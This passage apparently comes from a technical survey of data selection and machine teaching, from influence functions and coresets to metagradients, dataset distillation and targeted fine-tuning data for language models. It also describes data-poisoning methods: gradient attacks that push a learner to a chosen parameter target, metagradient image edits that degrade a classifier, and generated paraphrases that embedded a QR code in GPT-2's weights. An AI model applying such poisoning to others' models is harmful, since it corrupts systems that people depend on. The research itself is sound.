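In the selection rule, L need not be the loss on the full data. Raj, Mackey and colleagues (2020), in *Model-specific Data Subsampling with Influence Functions*, use the same kind of score to add examples that reduce the loss on a separate validation set. They note that a coreset guarantee concerns only the full-data loss, while their method can optimize any smooth function of the trained model. If that function is ½(θ − 2)², the method becomes a greedy search for a teaching set with the target θ = 2.

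Unlike a coreset, the method has no guarantee that holds for every solution. Raj and colleagues instead prove that it lowers the chosen function faster than random sampling does, provided the candidates differ enough in influence. They also show that the estimated change in loss is accurate when few examples are added relative to the existing set. Adding m examples to a set of M gives an error of at most a constant times (m/(M + m))², so the bound for adding 10 examples to 990 is 100 times smaller than for adding 10 to 90.

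A chosen set can also fit the validation examples too closely. To counter this on small datasets, Raj and colleagues sometimes add random examples instead of the highest-scoring ones.

### Two derivations of the same attack

For continuous data, the poisoning attacks of Mei and Zhu and Koh and Liang follow the same gradient, although the derivations look different.

Mei and Zhu start from the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero. Call this gradient F(D, θ). If the attacker changes the data D slightly, θ has to move so that F stays at zero, which gives

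∂θ/∂D = −(∂F/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂F/∂D

The first factor, ∂F/∂θ, is the Hessian. The second, ∂F/∂D, is the rate at which the altered example's gradient changes with its content. Koh and Liang derive the same product differently, by moving a little weight from the old version of the example to the new one and then letting the difference between the versions shrink.

For the input of (2,1) in the running example, both derivations give the rate of −0.3 that we calculated earlier.

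The equivalence doesn't extend to discrete changes, such as replacing one word with another. Mei and Zhu's method needs data that can vary smoothly, and they left discrete attacks to future work. Koh and Liang's formula covers discrete changes, but they didn't test such attacks. Mei and Zhu's method can also handle learners with constraints on their parameters, and it accounts for the attacker's effort as well as the result.

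Mei and Zhu used their method to reach a parameter target. They trained an SVM to separate good wines from bad ones using 11 measurements of each of 1,600 wines. The target was the set of weights that the SVM would learn if alcohol content alone determined quality. They repeatedly adjusted the measurements and retrained the SVM until its distance from the target was zero, with an effort score of 370. A simpler attack, which moved each wine just far enough to fit the target model, had an effort score of 515.

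Retraining after each adjustment lets such an attack move the learner far from the original model, because each new estimate uses the learner's current parameters.

### Sensitivity and influence can disagree

Sensitivity and influence both measure how much an example matters, but sensitivity is the worst case over all solutions, while influence is a derivative at one solution. An example can therefore have the highest sensitivity in a dataset and zero influence.

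Suppose the one-parameter learner, without its penalty, trains on (1,2), (1,0) and (3,3). The solution is θ = 11/11 = 1, and the examples compare as follows:

| Example | Sensitivity | Influence on θ |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| (1,0) | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| (3,3) | 0.82 | 0 |

The line passes through (3,3), so removing this example leaves θ at 1. A coreset still needs it, because solutions other than θ = 1 fit it badly. At θ = 2 it accounts for 9 of the total squared error of 13. Without it, however the other two examples are weighted, their weighted squared error differs from the total by at least 69% for some θ.

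Hammoudeh and Lowd write that some coreset methods sample each example in proportion to its "influence". This is true in the everyday sense of the word, but sampling in proportion to the influence in the table would never select (3,3).

Leverage, the share of the Hessian that comes from one example, connects coresets and influence functions more closely. Raj and colleagues note that sampling by leverage gives coresets for least squares, and that leverage is often closely related to the influence function of a suitable loss. The leverage of (3,3) is 9/11, or about 0.82, the same as its sensitivity. It is also the derivative of the prediction at x = 3 with respect to the example's label, so raising the label slightly raises the prediction by 0.82 times as much. So although (3,3) has no effect on the slope while its label is 3, the slope would respond strongly if the label changed.

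### A subset can teach better than the whole sample

A teacher who knows the target can bring the learner closer to it than the full data would. In the running example, all three original examples bring the learner to θ = 1. If the target is 2, dropping (2,1) brings the learner to 8/6, or about 1.33, which is closer to the target and uses less data.

Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, call this super-teaching and prove that it works for two learners. One learner estimates the mean of a bell curve by averaging a random sample. With 100 numbers from a curve of variance 1, the average is typically off by about 0.08. A teacher who knows the true mean can show the learner only the number closest to it, which is off by about 0.01. The average of the best pair is off by about 0.0002. As the sample size n grows, the error from the whole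 sample shrinks as 1/√n, while the error from the best k examples shrinks roughly as 1/nᵏ.

The other learner is an SVM that places a threshold halfway between the closest two examples with different labels. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the inputs are −0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.52. The learner places its threshold at 0.1, the midpoint of −0.1 and 0.3, if it is trained on all four, but at 0.01 if the teacher shows it only −0.5 and 0.52. With a sample of n examples, the error shrinks as 1/n if the learner is trained on the whole sample, and as 1/n² if it is trained only on the pair most nearly symmetric about the true threshold.

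Ma and colleagues point out that coreset methods can't truly achieve this improvement because they have no access to the target. The improvement comes from the teacher's knowledge of the target, which reaches the learner through the choice of examples.

For other learners, they used a general-purpose solver to search for good subsets. In ridge and logistic regression with two parameters and samples of 16 to 1,024 examples, training on the chosen subset typically gave an error no more than 1.3% of the error from training on the whole sample. The subsets were large, containing between 50% and 92% of the sample, but the solver had no reason to prefer fewer examples.

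The method doesn't scale well. For the largest ridge regression samples, the solver took about 55 minutes. With samples of 32 examples, increasing the number of parameters from 2 to 32 raised the remaining error for ridge regression from 0.3% to 64% of the whole-sample error. For logistic regression, it rose to 82%.

Some learners can't benefit from dropping examples. If a learner estimates the upper end of a range by the largest number it has seen, its estimate is never too high, and dropping examples can only lower it. Ma and colleagues conjecture that super-teaching works for learners whose estimates follow a bell curve around the true value in large samples.

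In deep learning, some definitions of coreset selection allow the subset to outperform the whole pool. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), for example, describes the goal as performance "similar to or better than" that of training on the whole pool. A subset can do better, even when the target parameters are unknown, if the pool contains harmful examples or if the teacher cares about only some of the learner's behaviour.

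*In2Core* (2024) tried to do this by ranking 50,000 fine-tuning dialogues by their influence on a separate set of 250 and keeping the best half. The evidence of an improvement is inconsistent. According to the text, the chosen half gave better predictions on the 250 dialogues than the full set did, but according to the caption of the results chart, it beat every alternative except the full set. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a small language model scored 30% after training on the chosen half and 32% after training on the full set. The method starts by fine-tuning a model on all the data, so it saves time only if that model is smaller or already available.

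### Active learning and curriculum learning

Active learning also selects examples, but before anyone knows their labels. *Active Learning with Low-Rank Structure for Data Selection* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop that trains a model, uses it to score unlabelled examples, and sends some of them to people for labelling. In the running example, an active learner could request a label at x = 2, but the label might be 1, which lowers θ, or 9, which raises it. Active learning can therefore look for informative inputs but can't steer towards a chosen θ.

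Active learning is more closely linked to coresets. In 2018, Sener and Savarese treated it as coreset selection, looking for a small set of inputs that, once labelled, would give nearly the same model as labelling everything. The k-center method from the previous section can choose these inputs without their labels because it uses only the inputs' positions.

Curriculum learning orders the training examples, often from easy to hard. The one-parameter learner minimises the sum of its losses, so it reaches the same θ in any order. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and the early examples can affect which one training reaches. Ma and colleagues liken a curriculum to a good starting point, whereas their teacher encodes the target in the examples.

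## Choosing data for a training run step by step

When training stops early, the order of the examples can matter even for the one-parameter learner. Suppose it starts at θ = 0 and takes three gradient steps of size 0.05 on its old data, which brings it to 0.875. The teacher may include (2,9) in one of those steps. The final θ is 1.1 if the example is included in the first step, 1.275 if in the second, and 1.625 if in the third, because each later step on the old data halves the example's effect. If training continued on the old data alone, θ would converge to 1 in all three cases.

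Neural networks usually train for a limited number of steps, so the result also depends on when they see each example. Formulas that describe the minimum of the training loss don't account for this timing.

### Teaching one step at a time

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied a teacher who gives the learner one example per step and knows its current parameters, loss function and learning rate. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the chosen example, and let η now stand for the learning rate. The learner moves from θ to θ − ηg, so its squared distance from the target θ* becomes

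‖θ − ηg − θ*‖² = ‖θ − θ*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η(θ − θ*)ᵀg

The teacher can't change the first term on the right, so it picks the example that minimises the sum of the other two. The last term lowers this sum for examples that move the learner towards the target. The middle term raises it when the gradient is large, because a large step can overshoot. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of an example and (θ − θ*)ᵀg its usefulness.

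Suppose the learner is at θ = 1, the target is 2, and the learner takes one step of size 0.1 on the new example's loss alone. The example (2,7) has a gradient of −10, so the two terms are 1 and −2. Their sum of −1 cancels the initial squared distance of 1, so the learner reaches 2 exactly.

The learner that refits all its data needed (2,9) instead, because the old examples and the penalty limit how far θ moves. Refitting with (2,7) brings θ only to 1.71, while a single step on (2,9) overshoots to 2.4. The step size of 0.1 happens to be the inverse of the old data's Hessian, so the step moves θ exactly as far as the influence formula estimates, including the 1.00 for (2,7) that was too high for refitting.

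The best example also depends on the learning rate. For the pool used earlier, one step from θ = 1 leads to these values:

| Learning rate | (1,5) | (1,6) | (2,7) | (2,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.40 |

At the lowest learning rate the teacher picks (2,8), which produces the largest update, and at the highest it picks (1,6), which produces a smaller one. Gradients also tend to be large early in training, so the rule favours easy examples at first and harder ones near the target, much like a curriculum. When Liu and colleagues taught a classifier to recognise handwritten digits, the teacher likewise moved from easy images to difficult ones.

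### How quickly the learner converges

The greedy rule looks only one step ahead, so it may miss the best sequence. Checking every sequence is impractical, since even four candidates at each of 20 steps allow more than a trillion sequences.

Liu and colleagues proved that a learner taught by the greedy teacher never converges more slowly than one given random examples, if one condition holds. Of any two learners, the one closer to the target must still be at least as close as the other after each has received its best next example. Without this condition, a good step now could leave the learner with no good next step. Squared error meets the condition when the teacher can use any input up to a fixed length.

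A stronger result applies when the teacher can create its own inputs. If it chooses an input proportional to the difference between the learner's parameters and the target, x = a(θ − θ*), the learner moves along the line through both. The step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ηaℓ′, where η is the learning rate and ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The learner approaches the target without overshooting when 0 < ηaℓ′ ≤ 1.

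If every step closes at least a fixed share of the gap to the target, the number of examples needed to get within ε of it grows only as log(1/ε). If each example halves the gap, 10 examples shrink it about a thousandfold and 20 about a millionfold. The result covers squared error, logistic regression and the SVM loss. It also holds for a teacher who can only mix inputs from a pool, provided some mixture points along the gap.

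A fixed pool gives no such guarantee. With the pool above and a learning rate of 0.05, the teacher picks (2,8) and then (2,7), which brings θ to 1.98. Any further example would raise θ to at least 2.13, so the teacher has to stop.

In experiments with fixed pools, the greedy teacher still taught ridge regression, logistic regression and SVMs faster than random examples did. It was also faster than training on the same chosen examples in random order, so the order helped. The teacher was given the target parameters throughout, and in a test on the last layer of an image network, those parameters came from a network that had already been trained. The experiments therefore show faster learning, but they don't show that teaching reduces total computation. Liu and colleagues also designed teachers that use only the learner's outputs.

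### Differentiating through the whole run

A teacher who cares about the model's final behaviour can use the chain rule to calculate how an example at one step affects the end of the run. In the three-step run at the start of this section, each step multiplies a small change in θ by 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Including (2,9) in the first step moves θ by 0.9 immediately, and the two later steps reduce this to 0.225. Including it in the second step changes the final θ by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and including it in the third changes it by 0.75.

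The three effects add up to 1.375, which estimates the change from including (2,9) in every step. The true change is 1.07. The estimate is too high because it leaves out the example's own curvature, which shortens the later steps, but it is closer than the 1.45 that the influence formula gives at the stopping point.

The factors of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 depend on the run, not the candidate, so the teacher can compute them once, working backwards from the last step, and then score every candidate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that this approach, unrolled differentiation, does not rely on the model having converged.

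A metagradient is the derivative of a training result with respect to a choice made before training. When that choice is the weight of each example, the metagradient is the exact influence function for that run.

Working backwards requires the parameters at every step, in reverse order. Storing every intermediate calculation would take terabytes even for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the largest model anyone had applied the exact method to by then had 300,000 parameters.

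Engstrom and colleagues reduced the storage with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves the state at only a few points in the run and recomputes the rest. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each, then repeats this within the last segment until it has k consecutive states in memory. After working backwards through those states, it deletes them and moves to the previous segment. For a run of 1,024 steps with k = 32, this requires storing roughly 64 states and running three times as many training steps. The repeated steps must be identical to the original ones, so the order of the data and all other randomness must be fixed. Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to compute metagradients for models with up to two billion parameters.

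### Why training has to be smooth

An exact metagradient can still be useless. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values for ordinary training procedures. Small changes can grow over a run. If each step multiplied a change by 1.5, 100 steps would multiply it by more than 10¹⁷. Even a finite derivative is little help if a tiny change in the data changes it completely.

They therefore looked for training procedures whose results change smoothly with the data. They test a procedure by training a model three times, once on the original data, once on data altered by one small step, and once on data altered by two small steps in the same direction. The procedure is smooth if the trained parameters keep moving the same way with each step. For a small image network, widening the layers, scaling down the final outputs, and moving a normalisation step ahead of the nonlinear functions made training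 smoother. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, which were not always smooth.

### Selecting data with metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues start with a random subset of the candidates, record how many times each candidate appears in it, and train on it. They use the metagradient to estimate whether giving each candidate a tiny extra weight at one training step would raise or lower the loss on a set of target examples. They then pick a random share of the candidates, add one copy of each that would lower the loss, remove one copy of each that would raise it, and train again.

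Metagradient descent is a form of greedy re-scoring that makes many changes per round and computes its scores from the whole training run instead of the final parameters. It did well in two tests.

In DataComp, a competition to choose image and caption data from the internet, everyone uses the same training procedure and the score is an average over 38 tasks. Metagradient descent improved on the previous leader by about as much as that leader had improved on unfiltered data. Its target examples resembled the test tasks, and some came from the same collections, which gave it an advantage.

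The other test was to choose fine-tuning examples from a pool of 270,679 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. LESS is an earlier selection method based on gradients.

| Training data | Reasoning (BBH) | Knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen by metagradient descent | 36.7% | 42.5% |

These gains are modest. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because their method adjusts hundreds of thousands of counts to fit a handful of target examples.

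Metagradients had a much larger effect when used to make a model worse. Altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one point. The same images lowered the accuracy of an ordinary, less smooth learner from 92.8% to 82.6%. Rewriting examples apparently lets a teacher move a network much further than only selecting them does, although making a model worse may also be easier than making it better.

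### How accurate are the predictions?

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores with MAGIC, which uses REPLAY to compute exact influence. They removed random sets of training examples, retrained with the same starting point and data order, and compared the actual losses with the predictions. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. The best existing methods, EK-FAC and TRAK (which compresses gradients by random projection), reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses well, whereas the other methods were off by orders of magnitude.

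The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%, because the effect of a large change is not linear, even though the derivative is exact. A teacher faces this problem with fewer examples than the test suggests, because examples chosen for their strong effects in one direction move the model further than the same number chosen at random.

The comparison also favours MAGIC because the other methods are designed to estimate the average over many runs. Getting that average with MAGIC requires repeating it with different random starting points.

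Bae and colleagues designed a cheaper approximation called SOURCE, which needs only a few saved checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, it replaces the 1/H in the influence formula with

(1 − e^(−ηKH)) / H

Suppose the earlier model, with curvatures of 100 and 1, is trained for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A pull of strength 1 on each parameter moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.39, while the influence formula gives 0.01 and 1. The difference arises because 50 steps are enough for the first parameter to settle but not the second. Damping has a similar effect, but its strength is usually a guess, whereas here the number of steps and the learning rate determine the size of the effect.

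SOURCE can also handle training in stages. If a second stage with the same length and curvature uses other data, it erases almost all of the first parameter's movement but leaves 61% of the second's. An early example's effect therefore lasts longest in directions that later data barely constrain.

Bae and colleagues trained networks on random halves of a dataset of small clothing pictures and compared the results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.46 for SOURCE and 0.30 for influence functions with EK-FAC. Averaging scores from ten models raised these to 0.53 and 0.45. SOURCE had a clearer advantage for models that had trained only briefly or on two datasets in turn. When the test removed only one example, every method was much less accurate, probably because of noise between runs.

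It would be wrong to conclude that MAGIC is twice as accurate as SOURCE, since one test removed 1% of the data from a fixed run and the other removed half and averaged over several runs. The methods also need different things:

| Method | Needed from the run | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | Final parameters | Curvature estimate and one gradient per example |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints and the learning rates | About six times as much as influence functions |
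| MAGIC | A smooth run that can be repeated exactly | Three to five training runs per measured quantity |

Explaining 1,000 separate predictions with MAGIC would take thousands of training runs. A teacher with one target needs only one metagradient, because the average loss on all the target examples is a single quantity. For a single test image, Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC much faster than EK-FAC and TRAK. SOURCE is more practical for answering many questions about one finished model, but it assumes constant curvature, which may not hold for large language models because their curvature can change drastically during training.

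### Deciding what to collect or write next

Influence estimates can also guide the collection of new examples. *GUILD* (Dass, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses MAGIC to decide which demonstrations people should record for a robot. A vision-language model proposes tasks that resemble the target task, and people record a few demonstrations of each. MAGIC then estimates how much each demonstration lowers the loss on a small set of target demonstrations. People record more demonstrations of the task with the largest average reduction, and the scoring is repeated.

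Repeating the scoring matters because more demonstrations of a useful task eventually add little. In tests with a real robot, this procedure improved average performance by about 25% over recording the proposed tasks equally often. It also did better on average than two experienced roboticists who planned their own data collection. In a test with an existing dataset of 49 tasks, training on the chosen demonstrations gave better results than training on the whole dataset, even though the dataset included data from the target environment. Each robot policy had only 20 trials per task, so the individual results are noisy.

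Thrush and colleagues used metagradients as the reward for the language model that wrote their Wikipedia paraphrases. Putting the QR code into GPT-2's weights took 98,304 paraphrases over 96 training steps, so the steering was precise but needed many examples. They ran that experiment only once.

They also compared ways of scoring the text on a smaller target, a 6-by-7 image of the number 67. Scores that accounted for Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, worked, but scores that assumed plain stochastic gradient descent did not. The similarity between gradients, which is what the metagradient reduces to with one plain step, was therefore not enough here. Only scores computed through all 96 steps with Adam produced a perfect image, on the second attempt.

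In another test, the reward was a lower loss on German text. The writing model learned to paraphrase English articles in German, although its instructions never mentioned translation.

### Dataset distillation

Dataset distillation creates a small set of artificial examples that should train a model almost as well as the full dataset, which is also the aim of a coreset. Its bilevel problem is the one Borsos and colleagues posed for coresets, except that the teacher reduces the trained learner's loss on the full data D by adjusting the content of an artificial set S instead of choosing and weighting real examples.

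The original method for neural networks computed metagradients by differentiating through training on the artificial images, then used them to adjust each pixel. This was slow, so later methods make the artificial images match the real ones on something easier to compute. Some match the images' features, some match the gradients at each step, and some match the path the parameters take during training. As with gradient matching in coreset selection, a good match during training doesn't guarantee the same final model.

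Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Distillation by Influence Matching*, tried to match the final parameters instead. They took a model trained on D and estimated how its parameters would differ if it had been trained only on S. They then adjusted the images and labels in S to minimize that difference. The labels were lists of probabilities, initially taken from the fully trained model, so each could carry more information than a single class.

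The theory behind the method is weak. A first-order estimate describes the effect of a small change, but the method uses one for the removal of the whole dataset. Tan and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of steps, so a run ten times as long has a bound about 10,000 times as large.

Their printed formula also contains only products of Hessians and gradients, so it omits the direct effect of an example's gradient, which is the largest term in a short run. For the three-step run above, the formula predicts that including (2,9) in every step lowers θ by 2.95, but it actually raises θ by 1.07. Matching these products may still be a useful heuristic, since the products for S and D agree when S and D affect training in the same way, but it is not the same as matching the final parameters.

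The method's experimental results are stronger than its theory. On Tiny ImageNet, ten artificial images per class gave 31.5% accuracy, 4.7 points more than NCFM, a recent method that matches features. On CIFAR-10, a single image per class gave 49.9%, and 50 per class gave 78.1%, about 0.7 points more than NCFM.

An experiment on CIFAR-100, with 50 images per class, shows where the improvement came from:

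| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Path matching (MTT) | 47.7% |
| Influence matching alone | 52.2% |
| NCFM | 54.7% |
| Improved path matching (DATM) | 55.0% |
| Influence matching with all additions | 57.4% |

The additions were to start from real images, learn the labels, and use early checkpoints before later ones. Without them, influence matching beat the basic form of path matching but not the improved one. Much of its final lead over older methods therefore comes from techniques that are not specific to influence.

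The artificial images became more realistic at first and then noisier, while the accuracy of models trained on them kept improving. The method requires a complete training run on the real data before it can create any images, so it saves computation only if the small set is used for many training runs.

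## Choosing fine-tuning data to change what a large model does

Exact metagradients are often impractical for a large language model, so people who choose fine-tuning data usually rely on a faster approximation. They take a few examples of the behaviour they want, look for training examples with similar gradients, and fine-tune the model on those.

### The usual recipe

The best-known version is LESS (low-rank gradient similarity search), which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. It builds on TracIn, a 2020 method that takes the dot product of the gradients of a training example and a test example at several points in training and adds up the results. Neither method uses the Hessian.

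The teacher starts with a query set, a small number of examples that show the target behaviour. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* used as few as 8 queries for GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, and 81 for BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The candidate pool is usually a large, general set of instructions and responses.

The next step is a short warm-up run on a random part of the pool. The same experiments used four passes over 10,000 examples and saved a checkpoint after each. The warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones, so each gradient has fewer entries.

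At each checkpoint, the teacher computes the gradient of the loss on every query. For every candidate, the teacher computes the update that the Adam optimiser would make after seeing it, because Adam's rescaling can turn an update away from the plain gradient. Random projection then compresses each of these lists to 8,192 numbers. The score of candidate z for query q is

Σₜ ηₜ cos(gₜ(q), uₜ(z))

where gₜ(q) is the query's compressed gradient at checkpoint t, uₜ(z) is the candidate's compressed update, and ηₜ is the average learning rate around that checkpoint. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. A positive score predicts that a small step on z would lower the loss on q.

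The cosine does not depend on the length of the update. If a query's gradient is (3,4), an update of (5,0) scores 0.6, and so does an update of (50,0). Ignoring length stops a few examples with huge gradients from filling the selection, but it also discards how far each example would move the model. For the one-parameter learner, (1,5) and (2,8) would both score 1, although one raises θ more than twice as much as the other.

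Finally, the teacher ranks the candidates by their highest score on any query and selects those at the top. Xia and colleagues selected 5% of their pool, which was still 13,533 examples.

### Separating the scores from the selection rule

Later methods changed the scores, the selection rule, the pool and the number of examples at once, so their results didn't show which change helped. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* tested the scores and the selection rule separately. It compared LESS with two methods that match examples by embeddings instead of gradients. RDS+ averages the model's internal states over the text, and EMBED uses a separate, smaller text encoder.

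The first experiment ranked about 198,000 candidates by their similarity to the queries, cut the ranking into ten bands, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest on all five tasks, so gradient similarity does predict the loss it is meant to reduce. With the embedding methods, similarity had little relationship to the loss, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss.

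However, a lower loss did not reliably lead to better answers. In the nearest band, EMBED's examples led to better test results than LESS's on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the queries. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to a few reference answers, while the test counts how often the model's own answers are right.

A second experiment varied the number of chosen examples from 500 to 10,000, with three runs for each setting. LESS did best on BBH, TyDiQA (questions in several languages) and MMLU-Pro (a difficult multiple-choice test), while RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Random selection usually did worse than the other methods when the sets were small, but the gap narrowed as they grew. On programming tasks, it did about as well as any other method at the larger sizes.

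These rankings changed with the candidate pool. When the candidates came from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, the embedding methods often matched or beat LESS on reasoning, programming and mathematics, while LESS stayed ahead on TyDiQA. In one case, Qwen3 4B Base scored higher on MMLU-Pro without fine-tuning than after training on the chosen examples. Many earlier comparisons left out the model without fine-tuning, so they could not have shown such a drop.

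The selection rule also mattered. Suppose candidates A, B and C have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to one query, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to another. The original LESS rule picks A and B, though neither is very similar to the second query. A round-robin rule picks the best remaining match for each query in turn, so it picks A and C. With the first pool, round-robin did best for small sets, and the original rule did worst on three of the five tasks. Rules based on optimal transport, which spread each query's weight over many nearby candidates, did better for large sets. With Dolci Instruct, no rule was consistently best.

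Assuming a strongly convex training loss, the same work proves a limit on how much the closest possible set can improve on a random one. The main term that depends on the number of examples, B, shrinks as B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With 8,192 dimensions, going from 500 examples to 10,000 reduces this term by only 0.04%. The theorem therefore does little to explain why random selection caught up, unless the gradients vary in far fewer dimensions.

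### When the highest scores make a poor training set

Taking the top of the list can do worse than choosing at random. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, made a pool of 5,000 GSM8K training problems and 5,000 general instructions from a dataset called Dolly. They used LESS-style scores to choose 1,000 examples for improving GSM8K performance, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on them. The averages over three repetitions were:

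| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 26.3% |
| Random, with the same prompt lengths as the highest-scoring set | 32.3% |
| Random | 38.9% |
| Highest scores within quotas | 55.3% |

The highest-scoring examples were all GSM8K problems, mostly with prompts of 30 to 66 tokens. The model fitted them more closely than it fitted any other training set, but it then did worst on the test. Each example is scored separately, so the thousandth short maths problem still ranks above every general instruction, even if the model has little left to learn from it.

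Under the quotas, half of the examples came from each source, with equal numbers from four ranges of prompt length within each source. On a smaller test of 200 questions, accuracy was 41.0% with source quotas alone, 10.0% with length quotas alone, and 65.5% with both. Raising the share of GSM8K problems from 50% to 80% lowered accuracy to 35.0%.

The test may partly explain the odd result that a model learned school mathematics better from a set that was half general instructions. It required an exact answer within 256 tokens, and every method scored below the few-shot results reported for the base model without fine-tuning. Some of the differences could therefore reflect how the models presented their answers, as well as how well they solved the problems.

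The results were also noisy. When Su and colleagues retrained models on the same selection with different random seeds, accuracy varied by up to 8.9 points. One of the three random subsets gave 52.9%, so the other two averaged only about 32%. Selection with quotas led random selection by 16 points, with a published margin of error of about 1.6 points, but that margin covers only the choice of test questions. Still, selection with quotas beat random selection in all three repetitions.

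### Pruning data for mathematical reasoning

Choosing among long worked solutions is harder, because it isn't obvious which of them teach a model to reason. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used influence functions with EK-FAC to prune LIMO, a small, carefully chosen set of mathematics problems with long worked solutions.

They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the whole set and compared its answers on 500 test problems before and after. Fine-tuning corrected some answers and spoiled others. For each training example, they estimated its influence on both groups of answers. They then removed the 10% of examples that contributed least to the corrected answers and most to the spoiled ones. They averaged the examples' ranks as well as their scores, which kept a few extreme values from determining which examples were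 removed.

The table gives the results on three mathematics tests and on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. Each percentage is an average over eight attempts per question.

| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 29.7% |
| All of LIMO | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 12.0% |
| Random 90% | 78.4% | 8.7% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| 90% chosen by RDS+ | 80.2% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
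| 90% chosen by influence | 81.1% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 16.5% |

Using influence to choose which examples to remove gave the best or equal best result of any fine-tuned model in the table. But each row comes from a single training run, and removing a random tenth of the examples also beat the full dataset on all four tests. Either the noise is about as large as the gains, or this model does better with less of this data. When Humane and colleagues removed half of the examples, influence still led on GSM8K and AMC23, while random selection was slightly ahead on OlympiadBench.

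Fine-tuning on mathematics more than halved the model's score on GPQA, a science benchmark, and pruning the data by influence recovered only a small part of the loss.

### Scoring by success instead of loss

Using the loss on reference answers is especially awkward for robots. A robot that learns by imitation trains to predict a human demonstrator's actions, but success means completing the task. A small early error can ruin an attempt even if most later predictions are good.

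Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, calculate the influence of each demonstration on the robot's expected success. They let the trained robot attempt the task several times and give each attempt τ a value R(τ) of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The expected value J depends on how the physical world responds, which nobody can differentiate. A standard identity from reinforcement learning avoids the problem:

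∇J = average of R(τ) × ∇log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the whole attempt. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the robot's actions, plus terms for the world's behaviour, which don't depend on the robot's parameters and so have zero gradient. The teacher can therefore compute the score that results from putting ∇J into the influence formula. This score is the demonstration's influence on the log-probability of the actions in each attempt, multiplied by R(τ) and averaged over the attempts.

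Suppose one of two attempts succeeded and the other failed. If extra weight on a demonstration would raise the log-probability of the actions in the successful attempt by 0.3 and of those in the failed attempt by 0.5, its score is (0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.1. The teacher should drop it, even though the demonstrator completed the task.

Training on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen in this way, gave state-of-the-art results on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark. Agia and colleagues report similar gains on real robots, and they also used the scores to select from newly collected demonstrations. The same identity would work for a language model whose answers someone can mark as right or wrong, but it would require generating and marking enough answers to get a stable average.

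### Reducing the computation

All of these methods examine every candidate, and most compute a gradient for each. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, requires storing intermediate results from every layer of the network. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this storage by only running the model forwards.

ZOIF estimates the gradient of the target loss by shifting the parameters in random directions and measuring how the loss changes. It uses similar estimates to find s = H⁻¹∇Q, the vector in the influence formula that is the same for every candidate. It then shifts the parameters slightly along s and records the change in each candidate's loss.

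For the one-parameter learner with a target prediction of 6 at x = 3, s was −0.9. A step of 0.01 along s moves θ from 1 to 0.991 and raises the loss on (2,9) from 24.5 to 24.626. Dividing the rise by 0.01 and reversing the sign gives −12.6, the same score as before, without computing the gradient for (2,9).

For Llama 2 7B, this reduced the peak memory of the most demanding step from 34.4 to 13.3 gigabytes. Both approaches still took about 43 or 44 hours, nearly all of it spent scoring the 200,000 candidates.

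He and colleagues then used one ranking for three tasks together to choose 10,000 examples for Qwen3-0.6B. SQuAD tests reading comprehension. The ZOIF row shows the version with the highest average.

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | BBH | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 30.5 | 48.5 |
| Random | 45.3 | 34.3 | 69.5 |
| LESS | 43.2 | 33.4 | 78.5 |
| ZOIF | 44.1 | 34.7 | 77.2 |

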